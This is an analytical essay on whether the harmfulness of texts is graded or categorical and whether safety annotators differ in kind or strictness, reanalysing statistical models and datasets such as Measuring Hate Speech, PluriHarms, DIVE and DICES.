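The same mathematics shows why a handful of labels per text can't distinguish a continuum from a set of classes. Suppose three interchangeable annotators label a large set of texts, and equal numbers of texts receive zero, one, two and three "unsafe" votes. A continuum fits these counts exactly if the texts' chances of being marked unsafe are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two equally large classes also fit exactly if each annotator has a 21% chance of marking a text unsafe in one class and a 79% chance in the other. More generally, two classes can reproduce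 the vote counts from any continuum when there are three interchangeable annotators, and three classes can when there are five.

With a fourth annotator, the two models' predictions differ slightly in this example. The continuum model predicts that 20% of texts will get each number of votes from zero to four, while the two-class model predicts 19%, 22%, 17%, 22% and 19%. The slight dip in the middle is the only sign of two groups, and a researcher would need several hundred texts to detect it reliably. *AfriGuard* collected three labels per prompt, which works for finding a majority but not for telling two classes from a continuum.

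### Aggregation methods that assume an answer

Developers rarely compare these models. They usually want one label per text, and the methods they use to combine annotations already assume either categories or a continuum.

The best-known latent class model for annotation is the Dawid-Skene model. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 for working out patients' true responses from inconsistent records, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a "workhorse for crowdsourcing". It assumes that each item has one true class, and it estimates how often each annotator gives each label to items of each class. Annotators who confuse classes get less weight. With two labels, according to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020), it is the same as the standard two-class latent class model. But in latent class analysis researchers can vary the number of classes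 and see what fits, while Dawid-Skene uses one class per label, so asking annotators for "safe" or "unsafe" always produces two classes.

Safety researchers make the same assumption when they model AI judges. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), the latent variable for the SafeRLHF dataset is whether an answer is unsafe, coded 1 or 0, and a judge model's verdict is a noisy version of it. This coding cannot represent an answer as somewhat unsafe. Rasch models of hate speech ratings instead assume that the truth is a position on a scale, and they would place texts on that scale even if there were only two kinds.

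GLAD, an extension of Dawid-Skene, shows how easily one assumption can pass for the other. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, each text has a true label and also an easiness β, each annotator has an ability α, and

P(annotator gives the true label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

If θ equals β for a truly unsafe text and −β for a truly safe one, with β positive, then the probability that an annotator marks the text unsafe is 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ)) in both cases. This is a latent trait model in which every rater threshold is zero and the "true label" only records which side of zero the text is on. A researcher can describe a text near zero as hard to classify or as borderline in harmfulness, and GLAD's equation fits both descriptions equally well.

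Comparing a class model with a trait model is more informative than examining the fit of either alone, but only if the models differ in no other way. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combined the ratings of five language-model judges with a trait model and with the Dawid-Skene class model, then correlated each result with human ratings. With 50 news summaries, the correlation was 0.545 for the trait model and 0.514 for Dawid-Skene. The correlations were 0.568 and 0.561 with all 1,600 summaries, and 0.439 and 0.438 with 19,725 translated passages.

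The trait model's lead on small samples probably has more to do with the order of the rating scale than with quality being continuous. Ahn proves that Dawid-Skene is generally less efficient even when true quality has only a few separate values. Dawid-Skene does not use this order, so on a five-point scale it has to estimate 20 probabilities per judge, while an ordered model needs 5 parameters. With only two labels, there is no order to use, so this disadvantage disappears.

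Both kinds of model also depend on local independence, which AI judges seem especially likely to violate. *CARE* (2026) points out that judges can share a bias toward long or formal answers, so their errors coincide. In an analysis that lets the number of classes vary, this shared bias could appear as an extra class of text. Human annotators given the same misleading instruction could produce the same result.

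### Different structures, identical correlations

A table of correlations cannot separate two groups from a single continuum, because both can produce the same covariances. In a mix of two groups, the covariance of two indicators is p(1 − p) × Dx × Dy, where p is now the taxon's share of the whole sample rather than of one window. On a single continuum, the covariance is the product of the two indicators' loadings, where a loading is how much an indicator rises for each standard deviation of the latent variable. With two equally large groups that differ by 2 on every indicator, each covariance is 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1. A continuum with loadings of 1 also gives a covariance of 1 for every pair.

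Molenaar and von Eye showed in 1994 that a model with K latent profiles (latent classes measured with graded indicators) can reproduce the same means and covariances as a model with K − 1 continuous factors. Three kinds of text can therefore have the same means and covariances as text that varies along two continuous dimensions.

This affects how to read factor analyses of AI safety. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyzed AI models' yes-or-no results on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts. The first factor was over seven times as strong as the next, which the paper used to justify fitting a single latent trait model. The dominant factor is reasonable evidence against a separate safety ability for each topic, but a population with just two kinds of AI model, well guarded and poorly guarded, would also produce one. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*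 (2026) rejected a clean one-factor account of a different set of tests, HELM Safety. It compared only continuous statistical models, so its result is evidence about the number of dimensions, not about whether AI models fall into classes.

The equivalence covers only means and covariances, and the full distribution contains more information. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) found that if the data come from a single bell-shaped dimension, a two-class model estimated from the full distribution underestimates the covariances. The likelihood can then favor the continuous model, which is the right one. This works because the researcher assumes a particular shape for the continuum, but real scores often have a different shape.

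### Classes that come from skew

Imagine 1,000 texts whose harm scores follow a smooth, skewed curve, with many low scores and a long tail of high ones. (The curve here is an exponential distribution with an average of 1.) There are no groups. A researcher who expects each class to be bell-shaped fits one bell curve and then two. The two-class model puts 60% of texts in a low class with an average of 0.45 and 40% in a high class with an average of 1.83. The expected numbers of texts, rounded, are:

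| Harm score | Actual curve | One bell-shaped class | Two bell-shaped classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | 159 | 71 |
| 0 to 1 | 632 | 341 | 590 |
| 1 to 2 | 233 | 341 | 163 |
| 2 to 3 | 86 | 136 | 118 |
| Above 3 | 50 | 23 | 58 |

Using two classes instead of one raises the log-likelihood by about 250, when BIC requires only about 10 to justify the three extra parameters. The researcher could report a "mostly harmless" class and a "harmful" class, but both would be artifacts of assuming that each class is bell-shaped. More data would make the mistake look more certain, because the gain in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of texts while the penalty barely grows. If the researcher stretched the scale so that the same scores formed a bell curve, without changing the order of the texts, one class would be enough.

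BIC can also miss a class that exists. Adding a class with its own thresholds on ten five-point ratings takes 41 parameters, and in simulations with a few hundred cases, the penalty for them usually led BIC to reject a second class that was present in the data. Anyone comparing models on safety ratings should first simulate data of the same size and format, with and without separate classes, to see how often the comparison picks the right model.

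### Hybrids and tipping points

Borsboom and colleagues argued in *Kinds versus continua* (2016) that the choice between kinds and continua is too narrow. Factor mixture models allow both, as do grade-of-membership models, in which a case can belong partly to several groups. For example, a message might be part harassment and part threat.

Their more radical alternative has no latent variable at all. In a network model, symptoms occur together because they cause one another. Worry causes poor sleep, poor sleep causes fatigue, and fatigue brings more worry. A simple version shows how such a network can be continuous or categorical depending on the strength of these influences. Let m be the average state of the symptoms, from −1 (all absent) to +1 (all present), h the outside pressure, and J the strength with which symptoms affect each other. The network settles where

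m = tanh(Jm + h)

With J = 0.5, there is one solution for every level of pressure h, and m rises smoothly with h. With J = 2 and no outside pressure, there are two stable states, at −0.96 and +0.96, and nothing stable in between. A network in the low state stays there until h rises to 0.53, then jumps to the high state, and it drops back only when h falls to −0.53. The disorder would then be a continuum among people with weakly connected symptoms, who would differ by degree, and a category among people with strongly connected symptoms, who would be either ill or well.

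This doesn't transfer naturally to a single text, because one annotator's rating doesn't normally cause another's. It fits online discussions better, where one insult provokes the next and a thread can suddenly turn hostile. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses the same family of equations for AI judges, but only to account for the dependence between their votes, and it still assumes that each item has a hidden true label.

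Taxometric researchers have a fair reply to both the equivalence problem and the call for hybrids. The equivalence result concerns covariances across the whole sample, while MAXCOV tracks how the covariance changes from one window to the next. A wrong structure that reproduces the whole-sample covariances is unlikely to also reproduce the curves from every procedure, so the agreement between procedures that Meehl asked for is still informative.

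Disagreement between procedures can also be informative. In *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, 2,024 students answered questions about three kinds of achievement goal. When the researchers analyzed each kind separately, the average CCFIs were between 0.24 and 0.28, which clearly favors a dimension. When they analyzed all three together, MAMBAC gave 0.30 and L-Mode 0.27, but MAXEIG gave 0.54, and they called the result ambiguous. The most likely reason seems to be that they had put three dimensions into a test designed for one construct. Pooling ratings of insult, threat and sexual content into a single "harm" analysis could produce a similarly ambiguous result.

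Stamovlasis and colleagues applied both latent class analysis and taxometric analysis to children's ideas about science, where theory predicted distinct ways of thinking. Latent class analysis sorted the children into types, as it always does, but the taxometric results were ambiguous. The latent class results alone would have made the types look better established than they were.

### Evidence from outside the ratings

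When two structures fit the ratings equally well, more sophisticated modeling of the same ratings is unlikely to help researchers choose between them. They need to know what causes the difference between cases, what effects it has, or what happens when somebody changes it.

Psychiatry has relied partly on outcomes. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) bases its case for dimensions on taxometric findings and on evidence that daily functioning worsens steadily as symptoms increase. Even people below the threshold for a diagnosis can have meaningful difficulties. The equivalent for toxic comments would be to check whether readers become steadily more likely to leave a discussion as the toxicity score rises.

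A steady rise is weaker evidence for a continuum than it looks, because a taxon can produce one too. Suppose toxic comments were a true taxon and made up 10%, 50% and 90% of the comments at three successive scores. The share of readers who leave would still climb steadily, simply because more of the comments would be toxic. The two explanations predict different results at the ends of the scale, such as among comments that are almost certainly toxic. If higher-scoring comments in that range still drive more readers away, toxicity varies by degree at least within the toxic group. If the share who leave levels off there, a taxon becomes more plausible.

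Interventions are probably more decisive, and texts are much easier to alter than people. A researcher could soften an insult word by word, or delete steps from weapon instructions one at a time, and ask experts after each change how much harm the text could still do. A gradual decline in their ratings would favor a dimension, while a sudden drop after one change would favor a boundary and identify its cause. On a forum, moderators could remove the comment that started a fight. If the thread stayed hostile, that would fit a network past its tipping point better than a simple sum of rude comments.

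## Is the harmfulness of a text graded or all-or-nothing?

In most safety datasets, annotators sort texts into safe and unsafe, but Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) set out to measure hatefulness by degree. Their Measuring Hate Speech corpus, described in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They recruited 11,143 annotators in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and usually four of them rated each comment on ten items, ranging from mild (is the comment respectful?) to extreme (does it call for genocide?).

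### The Rasch equation

The researchers turned these ratings into one hate speech score per comment with a many-facet Rasch model. This is a latent trait model with separate terms for the comment, the item and the rater:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side compares two neighboring grades on the same item. pₖ is the probability that a particular rater gives the comment grade k, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next grade down. If the two are equally likely, the left side is 0, and if the higher grade is more likely, it is positive. The terms on the right all share one scale:

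- θ is the comment's hate speech score, which is the latent variable.
- δ is the item's difficulty, meaning how hateful a comment must be before raters choose the higher grades on that item.
- α is the rater threshold.
- τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving up from grade k − 1 to grade k, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

*Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), a longer first version of the same paper, gives a score of 2.69 to a comment saying that an ethnic group in Los Angeles should be deported or killed. The violence item has a difficulty of 2.22 and the genocide item 3.11. If both are yes-or-no questions, τ drops out, and for a rater with α = 0 the right side is 0.47 for violence and −0.42 for genocide. The predicted chances of a yes are then 62% and 40%. For a milder comment, which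 tells an immigrant to learn the language and scored 1.18, the chances are 26% and 13%.

In this model, the chance of a yes always rises smoothly with θ, whether the question is about genocide or rudeness. The equation has no sharp boundary for a comment to cross.

### What 94% reliability means

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the comment scores, "suggesting that 5-6 distinct strata can be identified". This sounds like the discovery of five or six kinds of comment, but it's only another way of stating the reliability. Reliability (R) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between comments and not from measurement error. Rasch researchers usually convert it into strata with two formulas:

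G = √(R / (1 − R))

strata = (4G + 1) / 3

With a reliability of R = 0.94, G is 3.96 and the number of strata is 5.6, which is how many levels the instrument can distinguish. If the researchers collected enough ratings to raise the reliability to 0.99, they would get 13.6 strata from the same comments.

High reliability doesn't show that hatefulness is a continuum either. Suppose half of all comments have a true score of −2 and half have a true score of 2, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The true scores have a variance of 4 and the measured scores a variance of 4.25, so the reliability is again 94%. The formula then gives 5.7 strata for a population with exactly two kinds of comment.

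Kennedy and colleagues assumed a continuum from the start. They offer their method for "any variable that can be theorized as a continuous spectrum", and they did not fit a latent class model for comparison. This is normal in the Rasch tradition. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that Rasch researchers look for data that fit their chosen model, rather than the model that best fits their data. When the fit is poor, they revise the items or drop raters.

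Kennedy and colleagues merged some answer options and excluded 31.6% of the annotators for reasons such as erratic answers, rushing and missing obvious targets. All ten items then fitted the Rasch model within the usual limits. This makes the scale more trustworthy, but it's weak evidence against a categorical model, because the team didn't try one.

Some of their results count against a simple division into kinds. Before collecting ratings, the researchers described eight levels, running from supportive comments and counterspeech through neutral, biased, hostile and dehumanizing comments to calls for violence and genocide. They picked ten examples of each level and collected between 500 and 1,200 ratings per example. The average scores of the hateful levels rose in the expected order. But hostile and dehumanizing comments had similar averages, as did calls for violence and calls for genocide,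 and some examples seemed to belong one level up or down. There are probably not eight distinct kinds, and the researchers considered merging both pairs.

Other results suggest that hatefulness isn't a single dimension. Under the Rasch model, every item reflects one scale equally well, so all pairs of items should correlate about equally after adjusting for their different difficulties. Kennedy and colleagues used a type of correlation that makes this adjustment and found values from 0.31 to 0.93. The highest was between the violence and genocide items, which Sachdeva and colleagues found were only weakly related to the rest. Disrespect and calls for violence may therefore be separate qualities, and one could be graded while the other is not.

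### A sample with a thin middle

If a plot of this corpus's hate speech scores showed a gap, the gap might come from how the researchers chose the comments. They estimated that hate speech makes up less than 1% of online comments, so a random sample would have contained very little of it. Instead, they trained models on 4,000 pilot comments to predict whether a comment mentioned an identity group and how hateful it was. They used these predictions to sort comments into five bins, then sampled heavily from the bins that seemed supportive, hateful or very hateful, and lightly from the neutral and irrelevant ones.

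Oversampling comments from both ends of the scale can create a gap that the original scores didn't have. For example, suppose the scores of 10,000 comments form a bell curve. A sample that keeps every comment more than one standard deviation from the average, and one in five of the rest, will contain about 3,170 comments from the two ends and 1,370 from the middle. A graph of its scores will show two humps with a low stretch between them. The real sample is probably less distorted, because the researchers selected comments by predicted hatefulness, which is an imperfect guide to the final score.

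Kennedy and colleagues warn that their score distributions describe the training data and not the platforms. An analyst could correct for this by weighting the sample back to its natural proportions, since every comment had some chance of selection. Random sampling wouldn't fully solve the problem, because if hate speech is a taxon that covers less than 1% of comments, its share of a random sample would be far below the 10% that Ruscio and Wang recommend for a taxometric analysis.

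The choice of comments also affects how clear-cut hate speech looks to annotators. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Sachdeva and colleagues found values below 0.5 on all ten items in the full corpus. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), human agreement on the same items ranges from 0.54 to 0.81, but these figures cover only the 70 comments that the original team had picked as clear examples.

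### The grades that raters could not use

The most interesting hint that harmfulness may be all-or-nothing comes from the answer options. Nine of the ten items had five grades, and the overall hate speech item had three ("yes", "no" and "unclear"). Sachdeva and colleagues describe how the team later merged grades to make the data fit the Rasch model better. The table lists the number of grades left after merging, alongside the difficulties from the first version of the paper.

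| Item | Difficulty | Grades before | Grades after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 | 5 | 5 |
| Respect | −2.26 | 5 | 5 |
| Attack or defend | −1.10 | 5 | 4 |
| Insult | −0.94 | 5 | 4 |
| Status (inferior or superior) | −0.51 | 5 | 2 |
| Dehumanize | 0.61 | 5 | 2 |
| Humiliate | 0.63 | 5 | 3 |
| Hate speech overall | 0.86 | 3 | 2 |
| Violence | 2.22 | 5 | 2 |
| Genocide | 3.11 | 5 | 2 |

The mildest items kept all their grades, while dehumanization, violence and genocide ended up as yes-or-no questions. According to Sachdeva and Boudol, the team reduced the genocide item to two values because the thresholds between its grades were miscalibrated for human raters. (They found similar trouble on all three items when language models did the rating.)

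When a rating scale works as intended, the thresholds τ rise from each grade to the next, so every grade is the most likely answer for some comments. For an item with three grades, "no", "partly" and "yes", and a comment with θ − δ − α = 0, thresholds of −1 and 1 give predicted answers of 21% "no", 58% "partly" and 21% "yes". If the thresholds are in the wrong order, 1 and −1, the predictions are 42%, 16% and 42%. Raters then mostly choose "no" or "yes", and "partly" isn't the most likely answer for any comment.

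People would answer like this if the quality had no intermediate degrees. A comment can be somewhat disrespectful, but it's harder to see how it could somewhat call for killing an entire people. Sachdeva and colleagues similarly suggest that a yes-or-no item may work better for genocide than a finer scale.

There are other explanations, however. Few comments in the corpus call for violence or genocide, so researchers have relatively little data for locating the thresholds of those items. The wording of the answer options may matter too. For dehumanization, violence and genocide, raters chose from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and someone who picks "agree" over "strongly agree" may be less certain that a comment calls for violence rather than judging the call to be milder. Wording can't be the full explanation, because the insult and humiliation items used the same options and kept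 four and three grades respectively.

An item can evidently lose its middle grades without measuring a category. The status item is the best evidence of this. It measures whether a comment presents a group as inferior or superior, and its options are explicitly matters of degree. It lies near the middle of the scale and nothing about it seems all-or-nothing, yet it also went from five grades to two.

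Raters can split on a yes-or-no question in a way that looks graded, even when most people have a firm opinion on it. Sachdeva and Boudol report that 65% of human raters called a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language dehumanizing. If dehumanizing speech is a true category rather than a matter of degree, at least a third of the raters misclassified this comment.

Kennedy and colleagues also estimated how sharply the answers to each item change as the hate speech score rises, where 1 is the sharpness expected under the Rasch model. If comments became calls for genocide at a definite point on the scale, and raters could see it, the estimate for the genocide item should be far above 1. It was 1.12, and the estimate for the violence item was 1.09. This suggests that the change is gradual, but only weakly, because if calls for violence are a separate quality from disrespect, they could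 have a sharp boundary that doesn't fall at any one point on the scale.

To establish a taxon, researchers would need several graded indicators of violence itself and enough violent comments to see how the indicators vary together. Merging the grades improved the Rasch scale but removed most of the information this analysis would need.

### Prompts rated from 0 to 100

Developers of chatbots care at least as much about dangerous requests as about hate speech. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 such prompts from 0 to 100, which produced 15,000 ratings. They gave an example for each end of the scale, a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and a request for help with child trafficking for 100.

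Li and colleagues designed their prompts to vary in harmfulness by degrees. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 versions of each, from completely benign (level 0.0) to unambiguously harmful (1.0). They then used a search algorithm to pick the final 150. Because they argue that most safety datasets contain too many extreme cases, they chose mostly intermediate ones, with 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels and only 2% from the two ends.

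The human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the intended levels, so people mostly gave higher harm ratings to prompts that the model generated for higher levels. They disagreed most about prompts from levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt they disagreed about asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

Li and colleagues describe the distribution of ratings as "heavily uni-modal", meaning that it has one main peak. This is only weak evidence for a continuum, because a sample that leaves out most of the extremes would tend to have one peak even if real requests fell into two well-separated groups. The Measuring Hate Speech team undersampled the middle of the range and the PluriHarms team oversampled it, so neither distribution shows how harmfulness varies among the texts people actually write.

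The larger pool of prompts could be more useful than the final 150. With 11 versions of the same request, researchers could check whether ratings climb steadily or jump at one step. This is close to the experiment of softening an insult word by word. They can't check this with the published ratings because the selection kept at most two versions of any request.

### Images chosen because people disagreed

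*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a set of 1,000 AI-generated images with the prompts that produced them. The 637 raters, recruited from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, gave 35,164 harm evaluations. They used a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

The images came from a collection in which six people had labeled each image safe or unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues selected the images with the most evenly split votes, starting with those split three to three. Unsurprisingly, their own raters also disagreed a lot, with an agreement score of 0.24.

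This selection removes the images that everyone finds harmful and those that nobody does, which should be the most common kinds if harmfulness is all-or-nothing. The main analysis compares groups of raters and reports how often they chose each grade, but it does not establish whether the images form clusters. Researchers could use a five-point scale to look for clusters, but this dataset would limit them to borderline cases.

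### Ten votes on racism

The fourth dataset has only yes-or-no labels, but more of them per text. For *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people label the same 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not. All ten labeled 23.8% of the comments not racist and 5.2% racist. They disagreed on the other 71%.

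That 71% doesn't necessarily mean there is a broad gray area, because votes often split even when every comment clearly belongs in one category. Suppose every comment were either plainly racist or plainly not, and each of the ten annotators mislabeled a random 10% of comments. They would be unanimous on only 35% of comments (0.9^10 = 0.35). Votes would split further if annotators had different thresholds for calling a comment racist. One annotator called 379 comments racist and another 1,575, so at least 1,196 comments, or 40%, had split votes regardless of how the other eight voted.

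How evenly the votes split is more informative than how many comments have split votes. In the example with random mistakes, most split votes would be nine to one or eight to two, and only 7% of comments would get three or more wrong labels. If many comments get votes of six to four or five to five, random mistakes at that rate can't explain them. Cucco and colleagues report that most comments lie in the intermediate range, which fits a continuum better than two distinct groups labeled by careful annotators. Two groups could still produce this result if the annotators were careless or differed greatly from one another.

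The statistical model in this study places each comment on one or more continuous scales of racism. It estimated that there were two scales, with a correlation of 0.60, each reflecting the judgments of a different set of annotators. Comments that scored differently on the two scales tended to contain political terms. But Cucco and colleagues compared only versions of the model with correlated and uncorrelated scales. Both versions assume that comments vary by degree, so neither could have shown that racist comments are a class.

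In their main analyses, none of the four teams compared a latent class model with a latent trait model or used a taxometric method on the texts. The data are mostly consistent with graded harmfulness, but the teams either assumed it was graded or chose samples that could produce the same pattern even if it weren't. The racism labels are probably the easiest to reanalyze, because the same ten people labeled every comment, and ten labels per text can distinguish a continuum from a few classes far better than three can.

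### Which harms might be all-or-nothing?

"Harmful text" covers so many things that a single answer seems unlikely to fit them all. Rudeness is probably graded, since it seems to build up word by word, while working instructions for a weapon are more likely to form a category.

The boundary between working and useless instructions is sharper for some readers than for others. Suppose the instructions need ten steps and a reader can work out each missing step with probability q. With m steps missing, the chance of success is q^m. For a novice with q = 0.01, one missing step reduces the chance from 100% to 1%, so in practice the instructions either work or don't. For an expert with q = 0.9, one missing step leaves a 90% chance and three leave 73%. Researchers testing the same series of texts would therefore see an all-or-nothing effect with novices and a graded one with experts. Severity would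 still vary greatly among complete instructions, because a nerve agent can do far more harm than a firecracker.

Whether a text is a threat may be all-or-nothing, because in most cases the writer either meant to threaten someone or didn't, even if readers can't tell which. A split vote on "you should watch your back" may then reflect uncertainty about what the writer meant, while a split vote on a rude remark may reflect how rude it is. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving raters more context, such as the earlier messages in the conversation. If the votes then become closer to unanimous, with some texts judged threats and others not, the raters were probably unsure about a yes-or-no fact. If the votes stay split, a graded quality becomes more likely, although some threats are ambiguous on purpose.

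DIVE does not clearly show that violence is easier to classify than subtler harms. Rastogi and colleagues compared three existing judgments of each image, one from people trained in safety policy and two from guard models. All three agreed on 72% of the images that the team had classed as bias, 55% of the sexually explicit ones and 43% of the violent ones. One would expect the opposite order if violence were easier to classify. However, the order may reflect the judges more than the images, because nearly all the agreement on bias was agreement that the image was safe, and the more diverse raters often disagreed.

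Hate speech may be partly a category and partly a continuum. Most definitions require that a comment target people for something like their race or religion, and the Measuring Hate Speech annotators recorded these targets separately. Sachdeva and colleagues found that agreement on the target was above 0.60 for every type of identity except age, higher than on any of the ten items. For a given type of identity, the share of annotators who saw it as the target was most often close to either zero or one. So whether a comment is about a religious group seems close to a yes-or-no matter, while its hostility towards that group looks much more like a matter of degree. A factor mixture model would be a natural way to test this.

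## When annotators disagree, do they differ in kind or in strictness?

If half the annotators mark a text as unsafe and half don't, they may still agree about how harmful it is compared with other texts and differ only in their thresholds, with strict annotators marking milder texts than lenient ones do. They could also fall into two camps, one that marks anything offensive and one that marks only serious danger, with nobody in between. Or they may have different constructs in mind, so that one person is rating rudeness and another the risk that somebody gets hurt. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, suggest something like this for hate speech, where annotators may bring different "mental schemas" to the same post.

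### Following raters across texts

If rater thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, on the same scale as harm severity, then 50% of raters will call a text of severity 1 unsafe, 84% a text of severity 1.5, and 98% a text of severity 2. If instead half the raters have a threshold of 0 and half a threshold of 2, 50% will call any text between those severities unsafe. A developer who sees only one text that half the raters called unsafe can't tell which population produced that result, or whether the raters were judging different constructs.

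Several texts rated by the same people are much more informative:

| Raters | Text A (severity 0.5) | Text B (severity 1) | Text C (severity 1.5) | Who marks the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds spread around 1 | 16% | 50% | 84% | Anyone who marks a milder text also marks the worse ones |
| Camps at 0 and 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | The same half every time |
| Different constructs | 50%, for example | 50% | 50% | A different half from text to text |

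If raters' thresholds follow the bell curve, 68% of raters call text A safe and text C unsafe. If raters fall into the two camps, each rater gives both texts the same label. Different constructs produce crossings, where Ana marks A but not B and Ben marks B but not A. A single ordering of the texts with one threshold per person cannot account for both raters' answers.

Careless answers also produce crossings, so showing annotators some texts twice helps to measure how often they contradict themselves. Two groups of annotators that lie close together, with some spread within each, can look much like a single bell curve. Still, Cucco and colleagues needed two scales to model ten annotators' labels in the Italian racism data, which fits a difference in constructs better than a pure difference in strictness.

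### Two humps without two kinds

Differences between raters also affect what vote shares can tell us about the texts. If thresholds follow a bell curve, then

vote share = Φ((severity − average threshold) / standard deviation of thresholds)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose harm severity is perfectly continuous too, with a bell curve that has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what percentage of texts would fall in each range of vote shares if very many people rated them (figures rounded).

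| Standard deviation of thresholds | Vote share 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% |

When annotators' thresholds vary less than the texts' severity, most texts fall above or below nearly everyone's threshold, and the vote shares cluster near zero and one. So two clusters don't prove that there are two kinds of text. This weakens one of the better hints of a category in the hate speech corpus, where the share of annotators who saw a given identity as the target was usually close to zero or one. Annotators with nearly the same threshold for "about religion" could produce that pattern even if being about religion is a matter of degree.

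A single hump doesn't prove a continuum either. If two kinds of text had severities of 0.5 and 1.5, and raters' thresholds had a standard deviation of 2, the average vote shares would be 40% and 60%. With only ten raters per text, chance variation would blur the two groups into one hump.

### Do demographic groups form camps?

Researchers usually compare raters by race, gender, age or country, because datasets rarely contain much else about them. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022), Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues studied 4,276 Black and white annotators from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They fitted the Rasch model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, which gave each annotator two thresholds. The median Black annotator's odds of choosing a higher grade were 1.42 times as great for a comment about Black people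 as for an equally hateful comment about white people, enough to raise a 50% chance to 59%. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97.

One threshold per annotator isn't quite enough, because an annotator's threshold depends somewhat on whom the comment is about. But annotators don't seem to split into two camps by race. The difference between an annotator's two thresholds varied widely among both Black and white annotators. Annotators of the same race also agreed with one another about as much as annotators in general did, whereas two camps would have raised agreement within each race.

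Sachdeva and colleagues then estimated a separate adjustment for each annotator and target, and most of these didn't differ significantly from zero. This is weak evidence that individuals are alike, because the average annotator had rated at most about six of these comments.

The results for the DIVE images are similar. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh et al., 2024) divides each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders, so a value of 1 means group membership makes no difference. Black raters scored about 1.1, and no other ethnicity, age group or gender scored above 1.06. Some narrower groups scored higher, with 1.38 for Black raters from Generation Z and 1.29 for Black millennials.

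*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) estimates how much of the variation between raters demographic and cultural groups explain. One of its datasets, DICES-990, has 119 raters from India and the United States judging 990 chatbot conversations, with about 52 ratings per conversation. The basic model gives each rater one number for general strictness and each conversation one number for how unsafe it seems. Adding age, gender and ethnicity to the model reduced the variance in strictness by 7.4%. Adding cultural zone instead (a grouping of countries by their values in an international survey) reduced it by 7.6%.

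These are percentages of the variance in strictness between raters, not of all the variation in the ratings. More than nine tenths of that variance remained in each case, and the average reduction across the eight datasets was only about 5%. If raters do fall into camps, their demographics are a poor guide to which camp they belong to. The model can't be used to find hidden camps, because it assumes that the remaining differences follow a bell curve.

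Saakyan and colleagues also looked for conversations that a majority of only one cultural group would probably call unsafe. They found 130 in DICES-990, or 13.1%. It was the Indian group in 107 cases and the American group in 23. A lower threshold among Indian raters could explain the 107 but not the 23. Some of the 23 are probably due to chance, though, because the researchers counted any conversation where a split was more likely than not. When they required a probability above 0.7, the overall rate for their datasets fell from roughly 10% to about 3%.

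That would fit a result mentioned in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026). In an earlier analysis of DICES by the same author, demographic groups differed in where they put the safety threshold, not in which conversations they flagged.

### Different ideas of harm

Individuals can differ in what they count as harm even if demographic groups mostly don't. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for such differences in DICES-350, where 123 people rated each of 350 conversations. For each rater, they trained a simple model whose rules predict "unsafe" when certain features occur together, such as a false claim by the user and a change of subject by the chatbot. They then compared these rules with rules learned from safety experts' labels. In a trial run, the method worked on two versions of GPT-4o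 acting as raters, which the researchers had told to treat either weapons or drugs as safe.

Some human raters judged the whole exchange, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others considered a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting, or if it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Raters who judge the wrong part of the conversation are clearly measuring a different construct, even though they would look strict in a dataset full of hostile prompts. The other rules could reflect a difference in either kind or strictness, because a rater with a low threshold would also mark mild failings such as a change of subject, and the models could learn only rules for rating a conversation unsafe, not for rating it safer. Raters who mark follow-up questions as unsafe but pass replies that most people mark would be stronger evidence of a difference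 in kind.

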